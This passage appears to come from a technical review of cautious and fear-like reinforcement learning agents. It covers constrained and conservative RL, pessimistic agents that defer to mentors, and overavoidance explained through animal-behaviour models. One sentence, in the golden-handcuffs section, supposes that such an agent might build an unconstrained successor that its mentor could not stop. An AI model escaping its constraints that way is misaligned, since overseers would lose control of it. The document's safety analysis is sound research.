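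Brain-SAD has the most elaborate biological model. A "norepinephrine" signal builds up with fear, F, and a "serotonin" signal builds up with 1 − F. Both fade over time, and the difference between them determines which policy takes control. If the two signals build up and fade at the same rates, their difference is a running average of 1 − 2F, so one smoothed fear score with a cut-off could replace both. Brain-SAD lets the rates differ, which adds some flexibility but no new information.

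Designers have still drawn ideas from the analogy, such as a lasting memory for danger, learning from other people's warnings, and a switch from planning to reflex as a threat gets closer. They can remove such a feature to test whether it helps. Rong and colleagues did this for Brain-SAD at two simulated junctions, with three rounds of 150 episodes for each version. When they removed the imagined futures, which left the choice between the two policies to chance, the success rate fell from 98.7 to 95.3 per cent at the easier junction and from 97.6 to 96.0 per cent at the harder one.

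They also tested the two policies separately. Removing the fear cost lowered the planning policy's success rate from 97.8 to 96.7 per cent at the easier junction and from 97.3 to 93.6 at the harder one. Removing the emergency policy's braking limit lowered success by 2.2 and 1.3 percentage points, and also removing its fixed limits on steering and acceleration lowered it by another 6.4 and 10 points. The largest effect therefore came from fixed control limits, which have no particular connection with fear. Several of the smaller differences are about the size of the variation between rounds.

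The comparisons between systems are weaker evidence about the value of a fear signal, because few include strong safety methods that don't use fear. PPO, DQN and soft actor–critic have no special protection against harm. The only agent built for safe RL in the Waymo test was FNI-RL, which is itself fear-based. Rong and colleagues did compare Brain-SAD with constrained methods and report that it did better, but they used their own reimplementations of the competing systems. A more convincing test of SAGE would compare it with an agent that has the same expert but uses a simpler rule for calling on it, such as a minimum time to collision.

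Most of the evidence also comes from simulators, where a crash does no harm and the designer can repeat it as often as the agent needs. The recorded Waymo traffic makes the scenes more realistic, but the crashes are still simulated. Hu and colleagues warn that poor sensor data or very unusual situations could make the fear signal trigger too late or unnecessarily. Their real robot moved at less than half a metre per second, a speed at which stopping is almost always safe, whereas a car that stops suddenly on a motorway because of a false fear signal creates a new danger.

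## Conservative and constrained reinforcement learning

Most engineers who want a cautious agent don't use any notion of fear. They may cap the harm the agent can cause, make it pessimistic about actions it has no data about, or let it pass hard decisions to someone more experienced. The resulting avoidance can look just like an anxious agent's, but it has different causes and responds to different evidence.

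### A budget for harm

A penalty for harm has to be in the same units as reward, so the designer must decide how many successful deliveries would make up for an injury. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids that decision. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an RL problem, and the constrained version adds a separate cost c for harm and a budget b:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

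A common way to solve this problem turns the budget back into a penalty, but one whose size can change. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times its expected harm, and after each attempt it adjusts the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (observed harm − b))

The driving system SAGE adjusts its penalty for fear in the same way.

At the passage where the trap springs 10 per cent of the time, entering brings a reward of 4.5 and an average harm of 1.9. Suppose the designer allows an average harm of 1.14 per visit. The agent enters as long as λ is below about 2.4, and each entry raises λ by an average of 0.76 times the step size. Above 2.4 it turns back, and each retreat lowers λ by 1.14 times the step size. Three entries raise λ by as much as two retreats lower it, so the agent settles into entering on 60 per cent of visits, which makes the average harm exactly the 1.14 allowed.

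No fixed penalty gives this result. With a constant weight on harm, as in intrinsic fear, an agent that always takes the better option enters every time if the weight is below 2.4, which exceeds the budget. If the weight is above 2.4, the agent never enters and leaves the whole budget unused.

The two agents differ even more once the trap is gone and only the scrape of 1 remains. An agent with a fixed weight of 3 would now gain 1.5 by entering, but it stays out and never discovers this. The constrained agent's multiplier falls with each retreat until the agent tries the passage again. It then finds that entering does less harm than the budget allows, and soon it enters every time. A budget above zero therefore makes the agent retest what it avoids, which counteracts information restriction. With a budget of zero, the multiplier can never fall, and a single injury may keep the agent away permanently.

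Such retesting is useful when the worst outcome is a scrape but not when it is death, because the multiplier changes only after harm has happened. A limit on the average also permits rare disasters. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 114 uses the same budget of 1.14. A designer can instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the harm.

Staying within the budget throughout learning takes stronger assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses two algorithms that guarantee this for constraints the agent does not know at first. Both assume that the agent starts with a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, that it is periodically reset, and that it can observe the costs. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) adds that such methods usually need a limit on how much harm one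 step can do. For example, if the budget allows an average harm of 1.14 per visit, the safe policy averages 0.5, and no visit can cause more than 10, the agent can try unknown actions on about 7 per cent of visits. If the harm from a single visit were unlimited, no such percentage would guarantee staying within the budget.

Mahajan and Seymour suggest that the Pavlovian fear system acts as a soft constraint of this kind, with one system seeking reward while another weakly limits cumulative pain. The match is loose because the fear weight in Pavlovian Avoidance Learning follows surprise, so an unexpected reward makes the agent more fearful, whereas the multiplier responds only to harm. Mahajan and Seymour also think people may trade some harms against reward but treat others, such as severe tissue damage, as limits. They list how to test this as an open question.

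### Distrusting what the data leave out

In offline reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from existing data, such as hospital records or driving logs. It harms nobody while it learns because it takes no actions, but this also means it cannot check its guesses. Suppose the records show that action A is worth 3 and contain no examples of action B, which is really worth −2. A neural network still produces some value for B. If that value is 5, Q-learning uses it to update the values of earlier states, because it takes the maximum over actions. The error remains because the agent cannot try B and correct it.

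Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a penalty to the usual training error:

α × [average Q of the actions the policy would choose − average Q of the actions in the data]

Training lowers the first average and raises the second. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the usual training error keeps the values of recorded actions from changing much, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of unrecorded ones.

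For a single decision with a stored value for each action, the effect is easy to calculate. Write π(a) for how often the new policy would choose action a, and d(a) for how often the action appears in the data. The learned value is then

Q(a) = average recorded reward − α × (π(a)/d(a) − 1)

Suppose the policy chooses two actions equally often, but one makes up 10 per cent of the data and the other 90 per cent. With α = 0.5, the estimated value of the rare action falls by 2 and that of the common one rises by 0.22. The estimate for the common action is now slightly too high, but the policy's average estimated value falls by 0.89. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that if α is large enough, the policy will, with high probability, earn at least as much as the agent estimates.

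The method worked best on mixed or scarce data. On recordings of a simulated walker that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 91 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. In the Atari game Q*bert, with 1 per cent of a large set of recordings, it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the better of two other methods. With 10 per cent, that other method scored 8,624 and the conservative agent 13,856. In Asterix, the conservative agent had the best score with 1 per cent of the data but not with 10 per cent. On one set of recordings of a robotic hand handling a pen, it scored 40, below the 57 achieved by plain imitation, which does not estimate values.

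#### When the deduction is too large

The formula also shows how the method can become too conservative. If the policy always chooses the best action and that action makes up half of the data, its estimated value falls by α. If the action makes up only 5 per cent, because most of the recorded behaviour was random, its estimated value falls by 19α. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated robots as the share of random data rose. The paper proposes tolerating departures from the recorded behaviour up to a threshold set by the designer, while still keeping the estimated value below the true one.

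More data in the same mix do not by themselves reduce the deduction, because the formula depends on proportions, not on the number of recordings. However, the α needed for the guarantee falls roughly with the inverse square root of the amount of data, so four times the data would let the designer halve it. In their robot experiments, Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically, with a multiplier like the one for a harm budget, but that multiplier depends on the gap between the two averages in the penalty, not on how much evidence the agent has.

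In animals, the closest parallel to conservative Q-learning is neophobia, the fear of new things. Conservative Q-learning is less like Zorowitz and colleagues' model of anxiety, in which the agent assumes that it will later take the worst action, however familiar that action is. A conservative Q-learner assumes that it will later choose the best action, and lowers its value estimates only for actions that its data cover poorly. It would not keep its distance from a cliff if the data often included the cliff and the ways to avoid it. The parallel with neophobia is also limited, because a timid mouse can eventually inspect a new object, whereas an offline agent can't learn more about an unfamiliar action until someone adds data.

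### Assuming the worst of every plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter extended robust planning to dangers that nobody can list in advance. Their idealised agent starts with a very large collection of world-models and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. It then selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across the selected models.

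Suppose the agent at the passage assigns a 60 per cent probability to no trap, 30 per cent to a trap that springs one time in ten, and 10 per cent to a trap that always springs. Entering is worth 3.5, 2.6 and −5.5 in these worlds. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two worlds and enters. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and stays out.

The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to do so, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It asks the mentor when the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks when every option has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible because the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the mentor enters the passage and comes out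 unharmed, the agent can rule out the possibility that the trap always springs. Its worst-case value for entering is then 2.6, and it can go in alone next time.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and one action gives twice as much reward as the other, the agent comes to favour the action with more reward.

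Their safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent's set of models includes one that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so experience cannot favor the true one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it.

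The probability that the agent ever causes a given unprecedented event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × m)

where m is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model and c is the initial weight of the "pays nothing afterwards" model relative to the true one. With m = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this risk below 1 per cent takes a β of at least 0.9999999. A long period of actions by the mentor beforehand could raise m, and so make a lower β sufficient. The guarantee also assumes that the true world is in the collection and that a program can recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. It prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor does not cause it. Even then, the calculation is intractable for any but very simple collections of models.

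#### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design that gives similar protection. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, and a mentor takes over whenever the expected value drops to −1. A p of 2 per cent is enough to trigger the handover when L = 99, and 0.2 per cent is enough when L = 999.

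The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it, with a probability of 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent keeps up with its best mentor at all but a shrinking share of steps, and that the expected number of safety handovers has an upper limit proportional to L. Protecting against more complicated dangers raises this limit, because each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise an event doubles the L needed to guard against it.

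The design does not distinguish beneficial novelty from harmful novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it would block an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, however beneficial. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors if engineers can verify that these mentors are safe. They also say that experiments are needed to determine whether some value of L balances safety and performance well enough for real tasks. Nobody can run the exact agent, because its predictions are uncomputable. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

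### Asking before a mistake that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent must choose between two untried doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and has no way to tell them apart. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No learning rule can solve it by trial and error, because the first choice is permanent. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

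Plaut and colleagues (2024) gave the agent a mentor and asked how rarely it could consult the mentor. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the chance of avoiding one in every round is the product of the payoffs. A low average risk is therefore not enough, because an agent with a 0.1 per cent risk per round has a 63 per cent chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 rounds.

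They first proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so advice about one region doesn't help the agent in any other.

Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other, called local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

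extra risk from using advice given in x′ when in x ≤ K × distance between x and x′

With K = 0.1, advice from a situation 0.05 away adds at most half a percentage point of risk. The algorithm follows an ordinary learning rule but asks for help when no sufficiently similar situation supports the proposed action. The learning rule keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help limits how dangerous each one can be. The total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help both approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

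Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to agents that also have to earn rewards, in worlds with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets. They proved that the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's shrinks to zero, as does the rate at which the agent asks the mentor for help.

This independence may come slowly, though. The upper bound on the number of questions asked by the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 3 per cent of the steps when n = 1 and 53 per cent when n = 10. An agent in a more regular world could need far less help. The agent also needs a reliable way to tell which situations are similar, and the quality of its mentor limits its guarantees.

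#### Caution with nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut removed the mentor. Their agent can either follow an existing policy, which works well in familiar situations but might do unlimited damage elsewhere, or abstain and receive a reward of 0. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what acting would have brought.

An agent that always acts in the first round can provably suffer an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can safely find out whether acting is worthwhile, so a safe agent has to abstain in every round and may give up a reward each time.

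The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and divides the inside into small cells. It acts in each cell until the evidence shows that the cell is harmful, and it always abstains outside the boundary. The boundary's radius is the natural logarithm of the planned number of rounds, so it grows slowly, from 6.9 for a thousand rounds to 13.8 for a million.

Liaw and Plaut use the term "price of caution" for the rewards an agent loses by not acting outside the boundary. If 5 per cent of situations lie outside and acting there would earn a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.05 per round on average. They suggest that good results in one cell could justify extending the boundary around that cell, but their algorithm does not do this.

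### How help lowers the cost of caution

Suppose an agent at the passage thinks the trap is equally likely to be gone or to be certain to spring. Entering is worth −1 on average and turning back is worth 0, so an agent on its own should turn back. If the trap is gone, the agent misses out on 3.5 on this visit and every later one.

The calculation changes if the agent can ask a mentor who knows the trap's condition. Half of the time the mentor sends the agent in to collect 3.5, so asking is worth 1.75 on average, minus the penalty for asking. If the penalty is 0.5, turning back without asking is overavoidance, even though it was the right choice for the agent on its own. If the penalty is 2, turning back is the right choice for a single visit. But if the trap's condition will stay the same for ten visits, one answer is worth 17.5 in total, so asking is worthwhile even with the larger penalty.

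*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent should defer when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. High uncertainty alone does not justify deferring, since the expert may be just as uncertain or the stakes may be trivial. Help is most valuable before the agent commits to a course of action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that software agents may be unable to reverse actions such as deleting records, sending messages and completing payments, and that an early mistake can limit every later correction.

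### Sources of pessimism compared

| Method | What it is pessimistic about | Does the pessimism shrink with evidence? | Closest model of fear or anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm budget | Nothing in particular; it limits expected harm | The penalty falls when harm is below a budget above zero | A weight on punishment that adjusts itself |
| Intrinsic fear | States that resemble those before a catastrophe | Not reliably; avoidance can even raise the fear | A separate memory for punishment |
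| Pessimistic valuation | The agent's own later choices | No, unless someone changes w | Doubt about one's future control |
| CVaR | Bad luck | No, even with exact odds | Risk aversion and worry |
| Robust planning | The odds of harm | Yes, if the set of models narrows | An inflated estimate of danger |
| Conservative Q-learning | Actions rare in the data | Only if more data cover them or the designer lowers α | Neophobia |
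| World-models with a mentor | Plausible worlds and unprecedented events | Yes for known dangers; for new events, only once a precedent exists | A strong prior belief in hidden danger |
| Golden handcuffs | Anything new | Yes, as situations become familiar | Neophobia with a heavy weight on harm |
| Asking when unfamiliar | Situations unlike those the mentor has advised on | Yes, as advice accumulates | Fear of the unfamiliar, eased by learning from others |
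| Abstaining without a mentor | Everything outside a boundary | No, outside the boundary | Avoidance that prevents learning |

Several of these agents would behave the same way at the passage. If an agent still refuses to enter after learning that the true odds are good, it is not refusing because it overestimates the danger. The designer can then remove the agent's later choices, for example by having a reliable controller take over once it is inside. An agent that refused because it doubted its own later decisions should now enter, while one that gives extra weight to bad luck should still turn back.

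## When caution is justified and when avoidance outlasts the danger

An agent may be right to refuse to enter a passage, whatever mechanism produced the refusal. Judging whether its avoidance is excessive requires adding up the gains and losses across all the situations it can't tell apart, since it can't respond to them differently. For example, running from every noise of a certain kind may be the best policy even though running from the harmless ones protects nothing.

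### Alarms that are usually false

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle, because people put up with many false alarms from a smoke detector to be sure of hearing about a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of a noise that might come from a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack costs the equivalent of 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it pays whenever

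chance of danger > cost of responding / cost of a missed danger

which here is 1 per cent. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms. Strictly, that is the share among noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the share among all responses is lower, though it can still be very high.

Suppose running does an animal 1 unit of harm, an attack does 100, and lions make 100 out of 10,000 noises. Running from every noise does 10,000 units of harm in total, and so does ignoring them all. An animal that recognises every lion but also mistakes a tenth of the harmless noises for lions will run 1,090 times, which does 1,090 units of harm. About 91 per cent of its alarms are false. Better hearing would reduce the false alarms without making the animal less safe.

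The threshold is higher if the response protects only partly. If running prevents half of the damage, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a lion is above 2 per cent. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) gives a more general rule that compares the downsides of a defence with the harm it is expected to prevent.

Nesse uses the principle to explain why doctors can often suppress fever, coughing or anxiety safely, and why doing so is occasionally disastrous. For example, someone who can't cough after surgery may develop pneumonia. A designer who turns down an agent's alarms faces the same problem. If 2 per cent of the alarms are real, responding to all of them prevents twice as much loss as it causes. Yet an agent that ignored 50 alarms would have about a 36 per cent chance of avoiding an accident, and if it did avoid one, the alarms would look useless.

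There is some evidence that too little anxiety harms people. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) cites studies in which people with a low tendency to anxiety had worse long-term survival than people in the middle of the range, partly because more of them died in accidents as young adults.

### When retreat only postpones the danger

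Nesse's rule applies to one decision at a time. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows that it can fail when an animal faces the same danger repeatedly. In the paper's model, an animal gains a unit of food reserves by foraging and loses one by hiding. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it breeds once its reserves reach a certain level. At each step, it hears a signal that tends to be stronger when a predator is present. As predators become more common, the best policy is to require a stronger signal before hiding.

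A small example shows why. Suppose an animal has two units of reserves and needs three to breed. If it hides, it will have one unit left and must then forage no matter what signal it hears. If signals are as informative as in the main simulations and a predator is present 5 per cent of the time, the animal should hide when the chance of a predator, given the signal, is above about 7 per cent. If a predator is present 20 per cent of the time, this threshold rises to about 29 per cent, because hiding is less valuable when the forced trip afterwards is four times as dangerous.

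This reversal occurs only if hiding uses up something the animal needs and the danger is likely to persist. If the danger will probably pass soon, it makes sense to wait. If hiding leaves the animal's reserves unchanged, more danger calls for more caution, as in the usual conclusion. If the animal also faces a constant risk of death from other causes, such as disease, it should at first become more cautious as predators become more common, and then bolder.

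A robot with a limited battery is in a similar position. If it stops at every faint sign of danger in a building that is always somewhat dangerous, it may have to make its last trip to the charger at a more dangerous moment. Its designer can't judge how harmful one stop is without knowing what it will force the robot to do later.

### When hesitation pays

Anxious animals also hesitate before approaching something they have already decided to approach. In nature, waiting can make the approach safer, because the appearance of food may also alert a predator, which loses interest if nothing comes. But the food may disappear in the meantime, so waiting would seem pointless if the danger were the same at every moment. Dominik Bach proved in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* that waiting is the best policy when threat and reward are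 linked in this way, provided that the threat fades faster than the reward.

Suppose some food is worth 4, and the chance that it is still there halves every four seconds. An attack costs 10, and its chance starts at 50 per cent and halves every second. An animal that waits t seconds can expect

4 × 2^(−t/4) − 5 × 2^(−t)

Going immediately is worth −1 on average. It is best to wait about 3.1 seconds, when going is worth about 1.75. If the loss from an attack is 20 instead, the best wait is about 4.4 seconds. When the threat is constant, a larger loss may justify staying away altogether, but it never justifies going later.

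Bach ran four experiments in which 83 participants collected tokens that they could later lose. The threat was a sleeping predator in three of the experiments and a burst of static on the screen in the other. Participants approached more slowly when the threat was more likely to strike and, in general, when they had more tokens to lose. Yet the threat was equally likely to strike at every moment, so waiting did not make participants safer. Tokens disappeared after 1.25 seconds on average, so each extra tenth of a second lost them about 8 per cent of the tokens. They were therefore more cautious than the game warranted. Their hesitation would have made sense if rewards attracted predators, and Bach suggests that they came to the game with that assumption. He adds that a good fit between his model and their behaviour does not prove this.

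People also seem to adjust their hesitation to its consequences. Bach (2016), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, divided 38 people into two groups. One started each trial in a shelter, and the other started outside it, where the predator could catch them while they hesitated. The exposed group responded about 150 milliseconds faster. Between the first and second blocks of trials, their delay fell by 46 milliseconds, compared with 8 in the sheltered group. Bach interprets this as evidence that hesitation is partly a learned choice and not just a reflex. However, the predator woke less often for the exposed group, to make up for their longer exposure, and this could also have made them faster.

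### How avoidance removes the evidence against itself

Caution that was right at first can become wrong when the danger disappears or when the agent's first experiences were unusually bad. An agent that avoids an option learns nothing new about it, so the mistake persists, whereas an agent that is too optimistic keeps taking the option and eventually discovers its mistake. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this asymmetry the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

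Suppose an option pays +1 with 80 per cent probability and −2 with 20 per cent probability. It is worth 0.4 on average, so an agent that wants the best average return should keep taking it. Now suppose that each agent instead quits for good as soon as its average payoff falls below 0. On the first try, 20 per cent of agents lose 2 and quit. Another 16 per cent win 1 and then lose 2, which brings their average to −0.5. After two tries, 36 per cent of agents have abandoned a good option. More quit after later losses, bringing the eventual total to exactly half.

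The opposite mistake, choosing an option that is bad on average, does not last. If the option gives a reward of +1 or −2 with equal probability, its average reward is −0.5, and every agent that tries it will eventually stop choosing it.

An observer could easily mistake this for dislike of risk. None of these agents would ever quit if offered a sure payment of 0.4, but half of them eventually reject a gamble with the same average. Denrell and March made the same point about people and organisations: learning to repeat whatever has worked can produce the resistance to risky or new alternatives that researchers often attribute to a cautious temperament.

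An agent can protect itself by reacting more slowly, but it then loses more on bad options. If agents must try the option ten times before judging it, only about 12 per cent will have an average below 0 at that point. But ten tries of the bad option lose 5 on average, whereas an agent that quits as soon as its average turns negative loses only 1 or 2 in total. Denrell and March found the same trade-off in general, with slower or less precise learning making people more willing to try risky and new things but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

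Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when a learner takes an option less often after bad results instead of quitting it altogether. Such a learner corrects its pessimism slowly, while one that quits never does. Denrell also showed that most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will underestimate an option.

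Selective attention can create a similar trap. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports simulations and an experiment in which people developed a lasting bias because they attended to only some features of what they were judging. For example, an agent that has been hurt in two dark passages may avoid all dark passages and never learn that only the damp ones are dangerous.

### Optimal learners that stay afraid

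The agent in the last example used a crude rule, but Meacham and Bergstrom showed that some perfect learners get stuck in the same trap. They wanted to explain why anxiety disorders affect a minority of people. The smoke-detector principle predicts frequent false alarms in everyone, but it does not predict that a few people will become far more fearful than is good for them.

Meacham and Bergstrom modelled a fox that comes across a series of burrows and decides whether to dig at each one. The fox gets 1 if it digs and finds a rabbit, −1 if it digs and finds a badger, and 0 if it doesn't dig, in which case it also learns nothing. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one. The two environments are equally likely at first, and the fox has a 5 per cent chance of dying at each step from unrelated causes. Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the policy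 with the highest expected payoff and simulated foxes that followed it.

After 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of the foxes in good environments wrongly believed they were probably in a bad one. Only 0.2 per cent of those in bad environments made the opposite mistake.

The first figure follows from simple arithmetic. Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit cuts them to a third. When a fox has met two more badgers than rabbits, the odds are nine to one that the environment is bad, a probability of 90 per cent, and the best policy is to stop. In a good environment, the chance of ever having met one more badger than rabbits is 1/3, so the chance of ever having met two more is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11.1 per cent.

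Trying burrows again would not help on average. Suppose a fox that is 90 per cent sure the environment is bad keeps digging until it is three badgers ahead. It gains about 7 if the environment is good and loses about 0.9 if it is bad, which at these odds is an average loss of about 0.13. The frightened foxes in good environments are worse off than they could be, but any rule that helped them would have harmed the foxes in bad environments more in total.

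If the fox lives longer, with a 1 per cent chance of dying per step, a good environment offers far more future rabbits, so the best policy is to continue until it has met four more badgers than rabbits. The share of foxes that wrongly give up then falls to 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent.

#### Foxes that can listen first

Meacham and Bergstrom also let the fox listen at the burrow before deciding whether to dig. Badgers occupy a fifth of the burrows in both environments. They are much louder than rabbits in the good environment but only slightly louder in the bad one. Digging up a badger now has a payoff of −19, so a fox that considered only the present burrow would dig when the chance of a badger was below 5 per cent, as Nesse's rule implies.

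In this version, the fox learns a little from the noises even if it doesn't dig, so it can't hold a false belief forever. Even so, after 20 burrows 8.8 per cent of foxes in the good environment were too fearful and 4.5 per cent of those in the bad one were not fearful enough. Some of the overly fearful foxes had met a badger in a fairly quiet burrow. Others had never met one, but had heard a run of noises more typical of the bad environment. Meacham and Bergstrom speculate that the first group resembles people whose anxiety follows a trauma, and that the second resembles people who believe danger is hard to see coming.

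The model shows that bad luck alone can produce lasting fear in a learner with no defect, but not how many patients became anxious this way. Its percentages depend on payoffs chosen for illustration. It also omits fear that causes the feared outcome, as when nerves make a student fail another exam. Finally, its environments never change, and a fox that has given up is right to keep its belief at 90 per cent only because badgers never move away.

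### Guarding an injury that has healed

The same problem arises with injuries, where the danger is further damage to the injured part. Nesse and Schulkin apply the smoke-detector principle to pain and argue that much pain that seems excessive is normal, because too little pain can do far more harm than too much. But a person who avoids using an injured back doesn't find out when it has healed.

Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, model this as a decision under uncertainty about the state of one's own body. The agent is either injured or healthy but cannot observe which. It can finish the episode with demanding activity or with rest, and before that it can probe the injury, for instance by putting weight on a leg, or simply wait. These are the payoffs:

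| | If injured | If healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probing | −4 | 0 |

Here again, one mistake is worse than the other. Compared with the right choice, being active on an injured leg loses 500 and resting a healthy leg loses 200. An agent that had to choose immediately should therefore rest if the chance of injury is above 200/700, or about 29 per cent.

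Probing is worthwhile because it makes such mistakes less likely. If the agent thinks the chance of injury is 50 per cent, resting immediately is worth 0 on average, whereas knowing whether it is injured would be worth 100, and a probe loses only 2 on average. Mahajan and colleagues use this to explain why people prod and bend an injured body part even though it hurts.

They then simulated an agent that had recovered from an injury but didn't know it. When the penalty for probing the injury was 4, the agent probed, learned that it was healthy and returned to activity. When the penalty was 16, it preferred to wait. Waiting also provides information, but it takes about 36 observations to learn as much as from one probe. The agent therefore kept believing it was injured, and more of the simulated episodes ended in unnecessary rest. Even with a low penalty, the agent was similarly slow to return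 to activity if it started out too sure that it was injured. If it started out too sure that it was healthy and the injury was real, it made additional painful probes.

The probe was still much better than choosing blindly, since even with the higher penalty its expected loss would be 8 at a 50 per cent chance of injury. The problem was that another option had a smaller penalty but gave much less information. A robot could get stuck in the same way if, after a fault, it monitors its own vibration readings but never puts a load on the repaired joint.

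Mahajan and colleagues treat the agent's belief that it is injured as a stand-in for continuing pain and suggest that information restriction could help make pain chronic. They have not yet fitted the model to patient data, and they say they chose the payoffs rather arbitrarily. The model also leaves out healing, because the agent's true state never changes during an episode. Their suggestion may fit some studies of sciatica that found better outcomes in patients who began with muscle weakness, which is normally a worse symptom. Returning strength may give these patients a clear sign of recovery that pain alone does not provide, but other explanations are possible.

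### Wrong beliefs, extreme objectives and bad luck

Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of reward each time it avoids an option, loses 100 units in an accident, and faces a true accident risk of 0.5 per cent each time it takes the option. Over 1,000 occasions, avoidance gives up 1,000 units and prevents, on average, five accidents that would have lost 500 units, so it is overavoidance.

The first agent believes that the chance is 5 per cent. Avoiding the option is sensible given this belief, so the designer should correct the belief. The error may come from a starting assumption, a biased learning rule or data from a more dangerous place. Reliable information about the true odds will change this agent's behaviour, but if the learning rule is biased, the designer also has to repair it or the error will come back.

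The second agent estimates the chance of an accident correctly, but its penalty for an accident is set at 10,000, which makes its threshold 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. More evidence won't fix this, because the estimate is already right. The designer has to decide how large the penalty should be, or set a limit on harm instead. Making the penalty infinite does not avoid the decision, because the agent will then refuse anything with the slightest chance of an accident.

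The third agent has a sound goal and learning rule, but it had two accidents early on and stopped trying the option. Although its current belief is as wrong as the first agent's, changing its rule might make things worse, as it would for the foxes. A designer can distinguish these cases by running many copies of the agent in a simulated world where the option is known to be good. Suppose 11 per cent of copies would give up even under the best possible rule. If 11 per cent also give up under the agent's own rule, that rule is working as well as it can, but if 40 per cent do, it needs repair.

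These causes only partly match the earlier division into wrong problems, wrong solutions and wrong environments. Mahajan and colleagues, for example, count a mistaken starting belief about an injury as a case of solving the wrong problem. A designer does better to keep beliefs and goals separate, because evidence can correct only the beliefs.

An agent that gives up on a good environment after bad luck needs outside information to correct the mistake. In a fleet of a hundred robots that follow the foxes' policy in a good environment, about 89 will keep sampling and find out that it is good. If they share their results, the rest can return without extra risk. The designer should also check which lifetime the rule assumes, because a rule that is right for an agent with about 20 decisions ahead of it will make one with 100 give up too early.

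### When another test is worth its risk

An agent should test an avoided option again only if the result could change what it does. Brown and colleagues distinguish reducible uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the odds, from irreducible uncertainty, which comes from chance. An agent that already knows a trap springs one time in ten learns nothing useful by going in again, but one that doesn't know whether the trap is still there may find out in a single visit.

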